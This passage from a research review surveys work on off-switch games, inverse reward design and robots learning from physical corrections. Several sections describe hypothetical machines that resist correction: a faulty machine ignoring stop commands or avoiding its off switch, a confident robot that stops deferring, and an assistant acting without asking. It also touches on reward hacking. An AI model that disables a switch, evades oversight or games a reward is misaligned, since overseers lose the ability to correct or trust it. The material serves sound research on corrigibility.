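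They then gave simulated robots incorrect models. A robot that was missing some of the features that mattered to the human disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Suppose a car's designer leaves out passenger comfort and the passenger orders the car to slow down. If slowing down never improves any of the features the designer included, the car can only treat the order as a mistake. A robot with irrelevant extra features was more obedient and still learned what it needed.

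The learning method also affected how well a robot coped with a wrong assumption about how careful the human was. One of their robots picked the weights that made the human's orders most probable. A wrong assumption made all its estimated weights grow or shrink by the same factor, so it still ranked the actions correctly. The robot that would be optimal with a correct model could rank them wrongly, because the same error changed how strongly the orders counted relative to its initial beliefs.

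The simpler robot should also nearly always follow the first order it receives, unless no possible weights could make that order the best choice. Milli and colleagues used this to test whether a robot's model was missing something. Their robot obeyed the first ten orders unconditionally and checked how often it would have followed them if each had been the first. If that rate was too low, it concluded that its model was missing something and continued to obey. This robot did better than the ordinary version when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't. Milli and colleagues concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience until their models are better.

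### Errors that uncertainty doesn't cover

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) objected that the theorem doesn't cover the case where people most need an off switch, which is when something has gone wrong inside the machine. In one of his examples, a machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. The human knows which, and can tell the machine.

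In 10% of cases, however, a programmer has made a sign error and the machine calculates 2 + 52θ. It values the risky action at 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes that action whatever the human says. In 5% of all cases, the machine has this error and θ is 1, and the resulting loss of 50 lowers the average by 2.5. Even if everything else goes as well as possible, the average is −1.05.

Adding an option to switch the machine off, with a payoff of 0, doesn't help. The faulty machine treats the command to stop as evidence about θ, but stopping is not better than continuing under any value of θ it considers. If the programmers instead hard-code the machine to stop on command, the human can order the safe action and shut down any machine that disobeys. The expected payoff is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

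A hard-coded switch can also fail, because a faulty machine may find a way to avoid situations where the human can use it. Carey tried rewarding the machine for accepting shutdown. A large reward makes even a working machine switch itself off. If the reward exactly matches what the machine expects to lose by shutting down, a tiny benefit from avoiding the switch is enough to make the machine avoid it. He left the problem open, but argued that safety should depend on one small, verified piece of code rather than on the whole reward function being right.

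Designers could in principle include the possibility of a sign error in the machine's uncertainty, but Carey argued that they would also have to include everything else that could possibly matter, and no computer can reason about all of it. Similarly, he argued that a machine using the test that Milli and colleagues proposed could detect some errors but would still be incorrigible when it had others. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had themselves warned that an overconfident machine would be hard to correct. Their theorem remains true, but it does not protect against a machine whose designers left the true reward out of its model.

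### When the robot has nothing left to learn

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised an objection he called the problem of fully updated deference. A machine that defers only because it is uncertain will stop deferring once it has learned everything it can about what people want. In the table, the robot accepts correction from someone who is wrong a third of the time when it is 60% confident, but at 99% it ignores anyone who is wrong more than once in a hundred decisions.

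The human loses little if a robot that is right about what people want 99% of the time doesn't wait for her. But a robot can also become confident in a false reward, as the example of the two cups and the spill showed, and then it has no incentive to defer to the person who could correct it.

A robot might also stop deferring earlier. In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about the action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conceded that if there were other sources, the robot might disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide for itself. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two more reasons a machine might not defer. It might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain that it would learn people's actual preferences.

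Other researchers have relaxed further assumptions of the game. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for kinds of irrationality other than random noise. Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave showed in 2022 that the main results hold only if the robot can get human feedback without reducing the payoff. In the first example, waiting for a faultless human is worth 4 more than acting, so the robot should act without asking if asking lowers the payoff by more than 4.

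### Private information

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example where she doesn't. An AI assistant has some code that will delete files for a user. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of the operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is the old kind or the new kind. All four combinations are equally likely:

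| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks permission, the user has to decide without knowing which code the assistant has. On version 1.0 she should refuse, because the average of +3 and −5 is negative. On version 2.0 she should agree, for an average payoff of 2, so always asking is worth 1 overall. The best policy is to run old code without asking and ask only about new code, which is worth (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. So even an assistant with a correct model, working for a perfectly rational user, should sometimes act without asking her.

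In this example the user benefits when the assistant doesn't ask. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use deference as a safety measure, because even a well-designed assistant would sometimes avoid oversight. Garber and colleagues proved that always asking is as good as any other policy if the user knows everything the assistant knows, or if the assistant can tell her all of it. Partial remedies, such as giving the user more information or letting the two exchange a limited amount, can instead make the best assistant ask less often.

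### Learning while helping

In 2020, Rohin Shah and colleagues made a case for assistance games that does not depend on the off-switch argument, which may be weaker than it first seemed. They argued that assistance games are better than *reward learning*, in which a machine first learns a reward function from human feedback and then optimises it. The best-known form of reward learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method for training chatbots. As Garber and colleagues summarise the argument, the machine in an assistance game uses one policy for both learning and acting, so useful behaviour such as asking questions can emerge without separate programming.

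If the table-clearing robot has to finish learning before it starts clearing, it must either ask about the half-full glass straight away or guess. In an assistance game, it can clear the empty plates first and ask about the glass when the guest comes back, if it still needs to know.

Assistance games are hard to solve computationally, a problem researchers returned to years later with AssistanceZero, a method for larger games. In the meantime, assistance games were more useful for describing the goal than for building an assistant. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that Russell's team had clarified "what it is that we're aiming at".

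Lazarski and Fernández Fisac found a class of assistance games that a robot can solve exactly in one step, and their example shows why these games differ from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. A human and a robot take turns placing blocks. They have already stacked two, and each will place one more. The human wants either shape A, which needs both remaining blocks at the side, or shape B, which needs one at the side and one on top.

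Suppose the robot starts with a 20% belief in A, and the human, who does want A, places her block at the side. If the robot assumes she acts as if she were alone, it treats this as the only good move for A but one of two equally good moves for B. Its belief in A rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 33%. B still seems more likely, so the robot puts its own block on top and builds the wrong shape. Starting with a block on top would have made A impossible, so she has no way to get the shape she wants, even though A is on the robot's list and its code has no errors.

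A robot that expects her to teach it instead reasons that if she wanted B, she could have put her block on top, which would have left no doubt, so a block at the side must mean A. The robot then puts its own block at the side too and completes the shape. This works when every goal has its own signal and giving the signal takes no extra effort.

The mathematical results assume almost perfectly rational players, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested the method in simulation rather than with people. A person who wants B and isn't thinking about the robot might well put the first block at the side, and the second robot would then build A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that this robot still gives people more control, because its response depends more on what they do. But people have to know how the robot will interpret a block to use that control.

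## 2017–2021: treating a written reward as evidence

In an assistance game, the robot learns what people want from what they do. Most engineers still write a reward function instead, and the robot takes it literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), published a year after the first paper on assistance games, pointed out that writing a reward function is also something a person does, so a robot can treat the written reward as evidence about the true one, just as it would treat a demonstration or an order.

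"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to reach a target. She expects it to meet dirt paths and grass, so she writes a reward function that favours short routes, and dirt over grass. The robot then comes across lava and drives straight into it, because Alice hadn't thought of lava and gave it no penalty.

A robot that knew which situations Alice had in mind could do better. None of them contained lava, so adding a lava penalty to her reward function wouldn't have changed the robot's behaviour in them. The robot therefore can't infer from the missing penalty whether she minds lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people understand language. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that some aren't, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. The robot similarly considers what else the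 designer could have written.

### From the written reward to the true one

The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, as in earlier work on learning from demonstrations. Call the weights that Alice writes w̃, the weights she might really have in mind w, and the training environment M̃. She is more likely to write a proxy reward if a robot that optimises it behaves well in training by her true standards:

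P(w̃ | w, M̃) ∝ exp(β × w · φ̃).

Here φ̃ lists the average feature sums of the robot's behaviour when it optimises w̃ in the training environment, so w · φ̃ is how much that behaviour is really worth to Alice. The number β measures how good she is at designing rewards. This is the noisily rational model again, but the person now chooses a reward function, and the probability that she chooses w̃ depends on those weights only through the behaviour they produce in training.

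Bayes' rule then gives the robot's belief about the true weights:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w · φ̃) / Z(w).

P(w) is the belief the robot starts with. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every proxy that Alice could have written.

Suppose she had only two proxies to choose from. One makes the robot take a dirt path in training, and the other makes it take a shorter path over grass. She chooses the dirt-path proxy. If she minds grass, the dirt path is worth 1 more to her than the grass path, and if she doesn't, it is worth 1 less. With β = 1, the robot's belief that she minds grass rises from 50% to 73%, the same increase as when the person moved the papers away from the spill.

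The robot learns nothing about lava from the same calculation, because neither training path crosses any. Changing the weight on lava therefore changes neither the exponential nor Z(w). If weights of −10, 0 and +10 were equally likely before Alice wrote her reward function, they are equally likely afterwards.

Z(w) keeps a candidate for the true reward from seeming more likely merely because it gives larger rewards. Suppose one candidate gives 100 for reaching the target and another gives 1, and the robot reaches the target under every proxy. The exponential is much larger for the first candidate, but Alice's choice is no evidence for it, because any other proxy would have earned the 100 too. Dividing by Z(w) cancels the difference.

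Computing Z(w) requires working out how the robot would behave under every possible proxy. Each proxy is a separate planning problem, and there are infinitely many if the weights can take any value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One samples a limited number of proxies and sums over only those. The other sums over possible paths instead of proxies, which turns the problem into maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The robot works out what the proxy would make it do in training, then infers the reward as if Alice had demonstrated that behaviour β times. The better the robot assumes Alice is at designing rewards, the larger β is.

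### Uncertainty doesn't make a robot cautious

The robot now has to decide whether to cross the lava. The direct route takes 4 steps and crosses one lava square, while the detour takes 8. Each step subtracts 1 from the reward.

| Weight on lava | Route across the lava | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −14 | −8 |
| 0 | −4 | −8 |
| +10 | +6 | −8 |
| Average | −4 | −8 |
| Worst case | −14 | −8 |

A robot that maximises expected reward crosses the lava, even though it is uncertain whether lava is bad. It behaves like a robot that takes Alice literally and gives lava a weight of 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain in their appendix that maximising the average over many possible rewards is the same as maximising one reward with the average weights, so how uncertain the robot is doesn't affect its choice.

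They therefore used a planner that chooses the route with the best worst-case reward. It takes the detour, whose worst case is −8, over the direct route, whose worst case is −14. The inference identifies where the possible rewards differ, but the caution comes from the planning rule.

A pessimistic starting belief would also work. The robot that maximises expected reward takes the detour if the average weight on lava is below −4. For example, if the weight has a 70% chance of being −10, a 20% chance of being 0 and a 10% chance of being +10, the average is −6. But nothing in the training environment supports those probabilities, so a designer who hadn't thought of lava would need some general reason to give the robot pessimistic starting beliefs about unfamiliar things.

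Uncertainty does give the robot a reason to ask, as in the off-switch game. If Alice told it the true weight first, it would take the detour only when the weight was −10, and its average reward would be (−8 − 4 + 6) / 3 = −2. This is 2 more than it gets by crossing without asking, so it should ask if asking reduces its reward by less than 2. If it can't ask anyone, it still drives into the lava.

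One problem with planning for the worst case is that the robot's choice can depend on where the designer puts zero. Suppose the robot measures every reward relative to the route across the lava. That route then always scores 0, while the detour scores +6, −4 or −14 depending on the weight. The detour's worst case is −14, so the robot crosses the lava, even though nothing about the terrain or Alice has changed.

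A cautious robot therefore needs a reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three, and the best was the average behaviour from training, which makes the robot fall back on what it would have done there. They thought it worked because the test maps were similar to the training maps, and they noted that other tasks might need a different choice. The robot was also much more reliable when it considered the worst case separately at each step. Its belief was a limited set of sampled reward weights, so when it judged a whole route at once, it needed a single sample that gave a low reward to every dangerous kind of terrain.

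### Lavaland

The group tested the method in simulated grids called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The researchers measured how often the robot entered lava and compared it with a baseline robot that optimised the proxy literally.

In the first of four versions, the robot had a feature that detected lava, but the designer had only considered the other terrains. The second modelled reward hacking. The robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but on the test maps lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. Training couldn't show which sensor Alice's reward should depend on, so the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognised.

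The last two versions were more realistic because the robot had no feature for lava. Instead, each square produced 50 numbers, whose distribution depended on the terrain. The designer wanted to give the target +1, dirt +0.1 and grass −0.2. In one version, the researchers fitted a linear reward to the raw numbers from 1,000 examples of the three known terrains. In the other, they trained a classifier to label each square and assigned the rewards to its labels.

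Inverse reward design substantially outperformed the literal robot. The results with raw numbers were much like those of the first two versions, so the robot could avoid lava even though no one had defined lava for it. Every method did worse with the classifier, which was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as a target. The classifier also made inference harder, because the robot planned with the labels and couldn't see the differences they left out.

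No human designers took part, and in the first two versions the researchers picked the proxy at random. The literal robot lacked both the inference and the cautious planner, so the comparison didn't isolate the effect of either. A much simpler robot that avoided any terrain it hadn't seen in training would also have stayed out of the lava. The inference should matter more when a feature was present in training but never affected what the robot did, because the simpler robot wouldn't treat that feature as new.

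### Getting better evidence from designers

The first follow-up with real people, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018), used the method to make reward functions easier to write. Engineers usually adjust one reward function until it works in all their training environments, but a change that improves the robot's behavior in one environment often makes it worse in another. In this study, people wrote a separate reward function for each environment and the robot combined them.

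With inverse reward design, the robot combines the written rewards by calculating how likely each one is under each possible true reward, multiplying these likelihoods together and updating its belief. Averaging the weights would work poorly. Suppose one kitchen contains a vase but no person, and the designer leaves the weight on getting too close to people at 0. In a second kitchen with a person, the designer sets it to −10. The average is −5, although the 0 was never a judgement about people. Inverse reward design effectively ignores the 0, because that weight made no difference to the robot's behaviour in the first kitchen.

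In one study, 30 people recruited online used sliders to set the weights for five grid maps. In another, 60 people did the same for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person, a vase and a table. Across both studies, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average than writing a joint one and led to 69.8% less regret (lost reward) in new environments. To check whether the inference alone explained this, Ratner and colleagues also applied it to the joint rewards. The joint rewards improved in the grid study, but the separate rewards still did significantly better in both studies.

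The participants had an easier job than real designers because the researchers showed them the path the robot should take. They only had to find weights that produced that path, not decide what they wanted. In follow-up experiments on a wider range of grids, the advantage shrank to 25.7% less time and 43.6% less regret. Separate rewards helped most when each environment contained some of the relevant features but not all of them. The robot planned for the average reward, so it would have been no more cautious about lava than the one in the table.

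*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) dealt with features that are present in training but never affect the outcome. In its example, Alice builds an assistant that buys flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. At first she penalises only the price, and the assistant picks a $6 flight with a stop. When she adds a penalty for stops, it picks the $7 nonstop flight she wanted, and she thinks she has finished. She has forgotten about overnight flights because the assistant never wrongly chose one. Given a new set of flights, it buys a cheap overnight one.

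Ordinary inverse reward design can't recover her preference, because her final reward function shows only that the $7 flight was the best. In the active version, the assistant asks her to choose between two wrong reward functions. With one, it would buy a $6 overnight flight, and with the other, an $8 daytime flight. She picks the second, and the assistant learns that she would pay to avoid flying overnight.

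The assistant chooses the question with the greatest expected information gain, which is its uncertainty about Alice's answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew what she wanted. Suppose Alice always answers such questions correctly. If the assistant thinks both answers are equally likely, it gains 1 bit. If it is already 90% sure of the answer, it gains only 0.47 bits on average. Subtracting the remaining uncertainty stops the assistant from choosing questions whose answers are unpredictable only because Alice finds them hard.

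Mindermann and colleagues tested this with simulated designers on a task involving flights and on a navigation task. After as few as five questions, even randomly chosen questions with few options led to better behaviour in new environments than the ordinary method. Well-chosen questions did better still. The assistant could also learn a complicated reward with hundreds of interactions between features by asking only about simple linear rewards. However, they acknowledged that their method could not learn the weight of something entirely absent from training, such as lava.

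The robot can get that information if it can change the training environment. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) had the robot propose new situations in which to test the current reward function. The robot chose the situation it expected to be most informative about the true reward, and the designer revised the reward function in response. The paper tested this method on a simplified driving task in which a car had to merge into the leftmost lane around other vehicles and obstacles.

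With simulated designers, the method found good rewards faster than testing random situations or the most crowded ones. Some of the most useful situations looked easy. In one, the car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles. He and Dragan then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards over four rounds. They counted seven kinds of violation, including collisions and driving off the road. The experts' final designs caused the fewest violations when the robot had chosen the situations. The experts also saw near misses that a search for those seven violations would not have found, because a list of violations can leave things out just as a reward function can.

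This helps a robot handle lava only if the simulator includes lava. He and Dragan warned that a robot could still fail unexpectedly if the world it worked in differed drastically from the situations available during development.

### What keeps the method small

All these methods need a set of possible rewards that includes something close to the true one. If the robot in Lavaland described terrain only by its red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of the three would match what Alice wants. The method by He and Dragan lets the designer add a feature later, and the robot then recalculates its belief using every earlier reward function. But someone first has to notice that the feature is missing, a problem the laboratory studied in more detail in its work on physical corrections.

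Repeating the process doesn't help if designers keep making the same mistake, because the model treats a designer's errors as independent. Suppose an engineer forgets passenger comfort in ten driving situations, and the car brakes harshly in all of them. The car treats this as ten pieces of evidence that harsh braking is fine.

A cautious robot also gives up reward. In the lava example, the detour earns 4 less than the direct route on average, given the robot's beliefs. If lava is actually worth +10, the detour earns 14 less. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conceded that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava. A household robot meets unfamiliar objects all the time and would get very little done if it avoided them. The researchers expected that asking the designer further questions would be key to solving this.

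The amount of computation is harder to fix. In each round, He and Dragan's robot has to plan for every sampled reward in every situation it might propose, so 1,000 rewards and 100 situations would require 100,000 plans. This is manageable for a simple simulated car. If the robot has to learn each behaviour through reinforcement learning, each plan requires a training run, and He and Dragan left open how to combine their method with reinforcement learning efficiently. Testing even a few alternative rewards this way would mean training a language model several times.

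This may be one reason nobody appears to have applied inverse reward design itself to a language model in 2025 or 2026. Some work on language models does cite it, including *The Alignment Auditor* (2025), which proposes a Bayesian way to verify a model's objectives. The theoretical paper *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) similarly treats the true reward as unknown and the written one as a random approximation of it.

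The closest methods for language models make inferences from a model's behaviour. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, used inverse reinforcement learning to recover the implicit rewards of models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *IR3* (2026) compares the responses of an RLHF model with those of baseline models to detect reward hacking. These methods are meant to recover the objective a model has learned, whereas inverse reward design is meant to recover the one its designer intended.

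Developers of language models usually limit the damage from a flawed reward in a simpler way. They penalise the model during training for moving too far from a reference model that already performs well, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes. Like the best reference point in Lavaland, this makes familiar behaviour the default. But the penalty applies to every departure from the reference model, while a robot using inverse reward design has reason to hold back only where the plausible rewards disagree.

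Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues focused on non-language tasks, which have no such high-performing reference. Their method keeps the written reward and learns a correction to add to it. It trains a policy on the current reward, collects preferences between that policy's behaviour and that of a safe but mediocre policy, adjusts the correction and repeats. When the written reward ranks two behaviours wrongly, the method tends to lower the score of the worse one, because written rewards usually give too high a score to behaviour that exploits them. The method needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch when tested with simulated preferences on a set of reward-hacking benchmarks.

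They did not use inverse reward design because it assumes that the written reward already produces nearly optimal behaviour in training, which is false in the kind of case they wanted to fix. For example, a designer who wants traffic to flow might reward a high average speed, and the cars might learn to block a motorway on-ramp to keep the cars already on the motorway moving fast. If this happens in training, a robot using inverse reward design treats the blocked ramp as evidence of what the designer wanted.

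## 2017–2020: learning from physical corrections

Most people would push a household robot's arm away if it were about to spill their coffee, but few would write a reward function for it. Robots have traditionally treated such a push as a disturbance. The most common controller for robots in contact with people, *impedance control*, makes the arm behave as if a spring connected it to its planned path. The arm gives way when someone pushes it, which keeps the person safe, and springs back when they let go. If the robot is carrying a mug too high above the table, the person has to hold the arm down until the task is over.

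Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, argued that people usually push a robot on purpose, because it is doing something wrong. The robot chose its path by optimising an objective, so the push is evidence that the objective is wrong too. If someone pushes down on a robot's arm while it carries a mug, the robot should infer that they want the mug lower and keep it low after they let go. Inverse reward design, also from 2017, similarly treated a written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted.

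### From a push to new weights

The robot's reward at each moment is

r = θ · φ − λ‖u‖².

Here φ lists features such as the mug's height, θ lists their weights, and u is the force the person applies. Only the person knows θ. The last term penalises the robot for making people push it, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

This gives a partially observable Markov decision process in which θ is hidden and every push is an observation. The robot assumes that the person is noisily rational, so a push is more probable if it would lead to a higher total reward with the robot acting optimally afterwards. To use this assumption exactly, the robot would have to compute optimal behaviour for every possible θ while the person is still pushing. For a seven-joint arm, the state includes seven positions and seven velocities, plus the unknown weights. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues noted in *Physical Interaction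 as Communication* (2021), a longer account of the work, that recent solvers could not find an exact solution within a second even for a toy problem with four dimensions.

The group therefore simplified the problem. The robot plans as if it will learn θ at the next moment, which separates learning from planning, so it never acts just to find out more, such as by asking a question. It keeps a single best estimate of θ instead of a probability for every value, and plans one whole path instead of an action for every state.

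The robot still has to relate a force at one moment to a reward for a whole path. It does this by bending its planned path into the one the person seems to want:

corrected path = planned path + μA⁻¹U.

U contains the push at the moment it happened and zeros everywhere else, and μ sets how far the path bends. The matrix A⁻¹ spreads the change smoothly over neighbouring points and leaves the two ends in place. Without A⁻¹, only the point at the moment of the push would move.

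The robot then looks for weights that make the corrected path much better than the planned one, without moving far from its initial weights θ₀. It maximises

θ · (Φ_corrected − Φ_planned) − ‖θ − θ₀‖² / 2α,

where each Φ adds up the features along a path. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update for the first push, and later pushes work the same way:

new weights = old weights + α × (features of corrected path − features of planned path).

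The step size α is larger when the robot is less confident in its initial weights. Bajcsy and colleagues acknowledged that two earlier methods for learning from demonstrations and corrections used essentially the same rule. Their contribution was to derive it from the problem of a hidden objective and to apply it during the task, whereas earlier methods had improved only the robot's next attempt.

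The advantage of learning weights over just remembering the bent path is that a robot whose arm is pushed away from one obstacle also keeps its distance from the next. Losey and colleagues simulated a person who wanted a cup kept away from a laptop. The learning robot followed the desired path on its own after four corrections, while a robot that only bent its path needed more corrections and more effort from the person.

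They also checked how much the simplifications worsened performance. In a small simulated task, the fast method had a normalised regret of 0.62, compared with 0.55 for a version that kept a full belief about θ. That version considered only two possible objectives and, like the fast method, didn't gather information, so the comparison doesn't show how far both fall short of an exact solution.

### Testing the method on people

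Ten people from Berkeley, all with technical backgrounds, tried the method on a real seven-joint arm. The arm carried a cup in three tasks and made a different mistake in each: it tilted the cup, carried it too high, or moved it over a laptop. Participants did every task twice with the learning robot and twice with ordinary impedance control. The researchers chose the objective and showed participants the path to aim for.

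With the learning robot, participants used less force, spent less time pushing and got the robot to follow a path closer to the desired one (p < 0.0001 for each). On a seven-point scale, they rated how well the robot understood them at 5.1, compared with 1.7 for impedance control. But they didn't find the learning robot more predictable. One participant said that after a hard push it would sometimes "seem to fall into another mode".

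The ordinary robot could not learn, so it was a weak baseline. Each task also had only one unknown weight. With more than one, the robot has to work out which part of a push the person intended.

### One feature at a time

People find it hard to move an arm with seven joints in exactly the way they want. Suppose someone pushes a cup down and accidentally tilts it. The corrected path has 0.3 less height than the planned one and 0.1 more tilt. The robot initially gives height a weight of 0 and tilt a weight of −0.5, and the weight on tilt is already right. With α = 1, the original rule changes both:

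| | Weight on height | Weight on tilt |
|---|---|---|
| Before the push | 0 | −0.5 |
| After changing both weights | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| After changing only height | −0.3 | −0.5 |

The robot has learned to carry the cup lower, but it now puts less weight on tilt, so it does less to avoid spilling the coffee. After five pushes like this, that weight would be 0, and the person would have to teach the robot again to keep the cup upright.

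In its next paper, which CHAI announced in *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018), the group assumed that people try to correct one feature at a time. The robot finds the feature that changed most and updates only that feature's weight, as in the last row of the table. This method depends on measuring the features on comparable scales, and it goes wrong if an accidental change is bigger than the intended one. If the push had lowered the cup by 0.1 and tilted it by 0.3, the robot would have learned only to tilt the cup.

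Losey and colleagues compared the two rules using a clumsy simulated person who tended to pull the cup towards themselves. This person corrected the robot in an average of 5.24 time steps when it changed all the weights, and in 3.56 when it changed one.

Results with real people were less clear. Twelve participants used both rules in two tasks, and the researchers told them which rule the robot was following. The robot's weight on height was wrong in both tasks, and its weight on the cup's angle was also wrong in one of them. Changing one weight at a time led to significantly more accurate final weights when both were wrong. When only the height weight was wrong, the same rule protected the angle weight but learned the height weight significantly less accurately.

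This is surprising, because a rule that changes one weight should suit a task with one wrong weight. Perhaps some pushes tilted the cup more than they lowered it, so the robot ignored the part that people intended. In both tasks, the one-at-a-time rule made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants felt they had less to undo. But they didn't push significantly less, and the path the arm actually took didn't improve overall.

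### When the robot has no feature for what the person wants

Both rules assume that the robot has a feature for everything the person cares about. If a feature is missing, the robot attributes the push to whichever known features happened to change. Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, argued that a robot should track its uncertainty about people's preferences, which helps it avoid relying on a weight it has little evidence for. But Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, pointed out that such a robot still assumes one of its hypotheses is correct.

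Their solution was to estimate β, the noisily rational model's measure of a person's reliability, which designers usually fix in advance. The estimate is low when the person's behaviour looks poor under every objective the robot can consider, so it serves as a warning that the person may have an objective the robot hasn't considered.

For example, a robot knows that someone might want a cup lower or farther from a laptop. In fact they want it farther from their body, and the robot has no feature for that. Moving the cup away from their body also happens to lower it slightly:

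| Movement | Value if they want it lower | Value if they want it away from the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Down | 1 | 0 |
| Away from the laptop | 0 | 1 |
| Away from the body | 0.3 | 0 |

If both goals are equally likely at first and the person moves the cup away from their body, a robot with β fixed at 3 becomes 70% confident that they want the cup lower. After three such movements it is 92% confident, so more evidence has made it more confident in a wrong answer, as with the two cups and the spill.

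Now suppose the robot initially assigns equal probability to β = 0 and β = 3. After one movement, it assigns a probability of only 54% to the person wanting the cup lower, and 82% to β = 0. After three movements, these figures are 51% and 98%. The robot has learned almost nothing about which goal is right, but it has good evidence that β = 0, meaning that neither goal explains the person's movements. If the person had moved the cup straight down three times, the probability that they wanted it lower would have reached 95%, so estimating β doesn't stop the robot from learning when its features are adequate.

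*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) found the same pattern with demonstrations on a robot arm. The robot's model included efficiency, distance to the table and distance to a laptop. When a person demonstrated keeping a cup near the table, the robot identified the right weights with fairly high confidence despite noise in the movement. When the researchers gave it a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup away from someone's body, it spread its belief over all the weights and settled on the lowest values of β.

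This calculation is too slow while someone is pushing, so for corrections the robot uses a shortcut, which Bobu (2020), in *Detecting Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Robot Learning from Human Input*, summarises as

β ≈ k / 2(‖actual push‖² − ‖gentlest push‖²).

The gentlest push is the smallest one that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and k is a constant. If the actual push has a squared size of 10 and the gentlest has 9, β is k/2. If an actual push of the same size is mostly directed at something the robot has no feature for, the gentlest push might have a squared size of only 0.1. Then β is about k/20, and the robot changes its weights much less.

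### What to do when confidence is low

This way of estimating confidence came from work by Fisac and others in 2018 on predicting how pedestrians move. Their robot had a list of places a pedestrian might be heading for. Suppose a pedestrian heading for a door walks around a puddle that isn't in the robot's model. If β is fixed at a high value, the robot keeps predicting that the pedestrian will turn straight back towards the door, and may plan to drive through the space they are about to enter. If the robot lowers β instead, it predicts a wider range of movements and has to leave more room.

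A robot arm holding a cup has no equally obvious safe response. Bobu and colleagues suggested that a robot working jointly with someone could stop and ask what they want, while an assistive robot could ignore a push it can't explain and carry on with its task. In Milli and colleagues' work on obedience, a robot that detected a gap in its model followed orders instead. Ignoring and obeying are easier to reconcile for a push than for most orders, because an arm under impedance control still gives way while the person is pushing. It obeys for that moment without inferring anything about the rest of the task. But the person may have to keep pushing, as they did before robots learned from corrections.

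A low β also has more than one possible cause. The person may want something the robot has no feature for, or they may be bad at moving the arm. Other errors in the model of the person, which the group studied separately, can have the same effect. Bobu and colleagues also warned that a robot with many features can usually find some combination that roughly explains a single push, so it may mistake a missing feature for noise until it has seen many different corrections. They had tested only motion-planning tasks with a few features.

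A robot that detects a missing feature still has to learn it, so in 2021 Bobu, Marius Wiggert and others had the robot ask the person to teach it the feature directly. To teach it about a laptop, the person places the arm above the laptop, where the problem is worst, and guides it away until they are comfortable with the distance. The robot learns a function that should give each position a higher value than every later one, so ten recorded positions provide 45 comparisons. It then adds the new feature to its reward and uses the person's corrections to learn how much weight to give it.

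A single correction contains much less information about a missing feature, because the robot has to guess both what the feature is and how much it matters. The group tested the method on a real arm and had non-experts teach a simulated one. The person has to know what is missing and be able to demonstrate it in a steady progression, which is easy for distance to a laptop but harder for something like politeness. Bobu's doctoral thesis under Dragan, *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, was about this problem.

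### Corrections compared with ratings

Suppose a person gives the robot two out of five for carrying a cup. If the robot has three features, each of which could be too high or too low, the rating doesn't show which of six possible single mistakes it made. Pushing the cup down identifies the likely mistake and its direction, and fixes it before the task is over. Mehta and Losey similarly describe corrections as a way to teach fine-grained aspects of a motion, while preferences rank whole repetitions of a task.

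The moment when a person intervenes is informative too. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, studied 876 corrections by 120 people supervising a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. They assumed that the person sees the robot's behaviour getting steadily worse until they step in, and that the corrected movement is better than the one it replaces. Training on the period before the correction was best for predicting when someone would intervene, while training on the correction itself was best for inferring their goal. Adding the earlier period didn't significantly improve the inference of goals. Wang and Fitzgerald did not use the trained models to control a robot, so it isn't clear whether learning from the timing of corrections would mean people have to make fewer of them.

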